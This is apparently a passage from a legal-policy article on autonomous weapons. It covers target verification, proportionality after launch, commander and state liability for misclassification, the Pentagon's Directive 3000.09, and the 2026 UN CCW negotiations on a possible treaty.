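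The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the conclusion that Sari expects others to reject, that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They argue that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, which automated systems can't do. Most states disagree. That doesn't refute the argument, but it carries some weight because states' practice helps determine what a treaty means.

Trumbull takes a position between the two, arguing that legal duties apply to humans and can't be delegated to machines, but that people can meet them by making reasonable judgements about the weapon, the area and the time of use. This view may be closer to Sari's than it seems, since under both the machine classifies the truck and people are responsible for relying on the classification.

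The requirement that the machine verify well enough is also difficult to meet. Sari's argument shows that verification by machine could be lawful, but without published error rates for autonomous weapons in ground combat, it does not show that any existing weapon verifies adequately in a town.

### After the weapon is launched

The duty to check a target continues until the attack, so relying on an old database entry is not a complete legal defence. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian manuals require armed forces to keep reassessing a target even after it is on an approved list, and the British manual requires constant review of target lists.

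The legal status of some objects in a world model can change faster than that of others. A tank is a military objective by nature, meaning that its ordinary function is military. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and it regains its protection if it returns to purely civilian use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses this example to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only military objectives by nature. A classifier could correctly identify the vehicle as a bus both before and after the soldiers got off and still miss the change in its legal status.

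Article 57 requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, but does not specify to whom this must become apparent. Suppose the munition's camera shows pipes on the truck during the dive, but jamming has cut the link to the operator. If only a human's awareness counts, an army could avoid the duty by using weapons that never report back, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. A better reading is that an army must give the weapon some way to act on such information, either by itself or by alerting an operator.

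Proportionality raises a similar problem. A tank in an empty field and the same tank in a crowded street call for different assessments, and the operator may not know at launch where the weapon will find it. Sari argues that nobody can make the full assessment until the weapon has chosen a particular target, and describes several ways to comply:

- The weapon can send its data to a person, who weighs the harm. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
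- Software can weigh the harm itself. Sari reports near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and considers current AI not good enough at the value judgements involved.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects possible harm to civilians. This demands less of the software but rules out many attacks.

Breaking off is the safest of these for most targets, but it can't protect people the sensors have missed, such as the three behind the vehicle in track 0417.

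### Honest mistakes and known faults

The law does not hold commanders strictly liable for civilian deaths. Trumbull describes the test as whether they made a reasonable assessment in good faith, using the information they had or reasonably should have had. Because the test includes information they should have had, commanders cannot escape blame by declining to read the test results.

International judges have applied a similar test. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, appeal judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed that an object was in military use. Sari notes that in another case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were there and found none. A classifier's output is some evidence, but its weight depends on what the commander knew about the classifier.

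Failing to verify a target breaks the protocol, but it is not automatically a war crime. The protocol's most serious offences include wilfully attacking civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove than recklessness. A mistake of fact is a defence under the statute if it means the accused lacked that intent or knowledge.

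The invented cases below concern a commander whose munition destroys the truck carrying irrigation pipes.

| What the commander knew | Was the duty to verify met? | Could it be a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests on similar farmland had found no problem | probably | no |
| Nobody had tested the weapon on farm vehicles, and the commander did not ask | probably not | probably not, unless failing to ask was reckless |
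| Tests had shown that it often mistakes pipe trucks for launchers, and the commander used it there with no extra limits | no | possibly, under the recklessness standard |

If headquarters had the test report and kept it from the commander, much of the blame shifts from the commander to headquarters. The same applies to a developer who hides a fault, though that case might be more likely to go to a civilian court.

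The problem is harder when the error rate is known. If Trumbull's munitions meet 50 school buses and each has an independent 10% chance of being mistaken for an armoured vehicle, the chance that they attack at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. A commander who knows this can be almost certain that they will attack a bus, without knowing which one. The International Criminal Court's statute treats a person as knowing a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that a 99.5% chance meets that test.

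The defence would argue that every general in a long war knows some soldiers will shoot the wrong people, and nobody treats that knowledge alone as a crime. It is probably better to ask whether the commander could have reduced the error and chose not to. No international court appears to have decided such a case involving an autonomous weapon.

### Does responsibility fall through a gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. He reasoned that the programmers can't foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander doesn't control its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

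The usual reply, which the ICRC makes, is that a person always decides to use the weapon. The UN expert group's June 2026 draft, as quoted by Sari, stated that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". A commander who knowingly uses an unreliable weapon can be responsible for that choice, even if they did not choose the truck as the target.

This answers the cases in which someone was at least careless. It is less convincing when a labeller, a developer, a tester and a commander each make a small, reasonable decision and those decisions together kill a driver. Command responsibility doesn't help much either, because it concerns superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A munition is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. But this problem is not unique to autonomous weapons. At Minab, several people reviewed the school's entry over the years without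 correcting it.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Lawyers can therefore hold the state responsible without identifying the officer whose mistake caused the attack.

Claimants must still show a violation. If everyone took all feasible care and a hidden flaw still caused the attack, the state may owe the driver's family nothing under this law. The same is true when a carefully aimed artillery shell lands on the wrong house. States could close this gap by promising compensation without proof of fault, which would also give them a financial reason to find errors in their weapons.

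### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, apparently still in its January 2023 version, is Pentagon policy. It therefore binds American forces but not other countries, and the Pentagon can change it without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests should include decoys and false signals, although the directive does not list specific tests.

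Weapons must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. An attack on the pipe truck would qualify, because the commander intended to hit launchers.

The definition covers a wrong database entry less clearly. If planners tell a weapon to destroy a particular building because they believe it is a barracks, they intend to hit that building, even if it is actually a school. A sensible tester would still count this as a failure, but the wording focuses more on errors inside the weapon than on false information that people load into it.

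The directive also prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator from selecting targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Limits on time and area matter more for autonomous weapons, which may select targets without contact. The directive sets no maximum error rate for either type of weapon.

### The UN talks in 2026

The UN expert group argued for much of 2026 over how to write these duties into a common text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says that before the group's March session, some participants complained that the draft was missing previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That language was back in the draft by June.

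The July draft went into some detail. As the ICRC describes it, the draft would have:

- prohibited using lethal autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires
- required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable"
- required testing, including in "realistic and variable operational environments".

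The testing clause is useful because it addresses distribution shift. But "adequately" sets no error rate, so two armies could choose very different thresholds. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore the December 2025 draft's limit, which allowed attacks only on military objectives by nature.

States kept changing the text until the end. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a further draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its final report. The Dutch foreign minister announced consensus among 128 states, according to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, calls the adopted version heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

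The report is not a treaty, and states disagree about its legal weight. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding agreement.

The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Midway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

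In Løvold's account, the majority made repeated concessions during the last night. At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist also reports that American and Russian opposition prevented agreement on a treaty mandate.

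As of December 2026, autonomous weapons therefore remain subject to the general rules in the protocol and customary law, and to each state's own policies. Supporters of a treaty can keep negotiating under the convention, where Russia and the United States can each block a binding text, or they can negotiate elsewhere. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but it would not bind states that refused to join.
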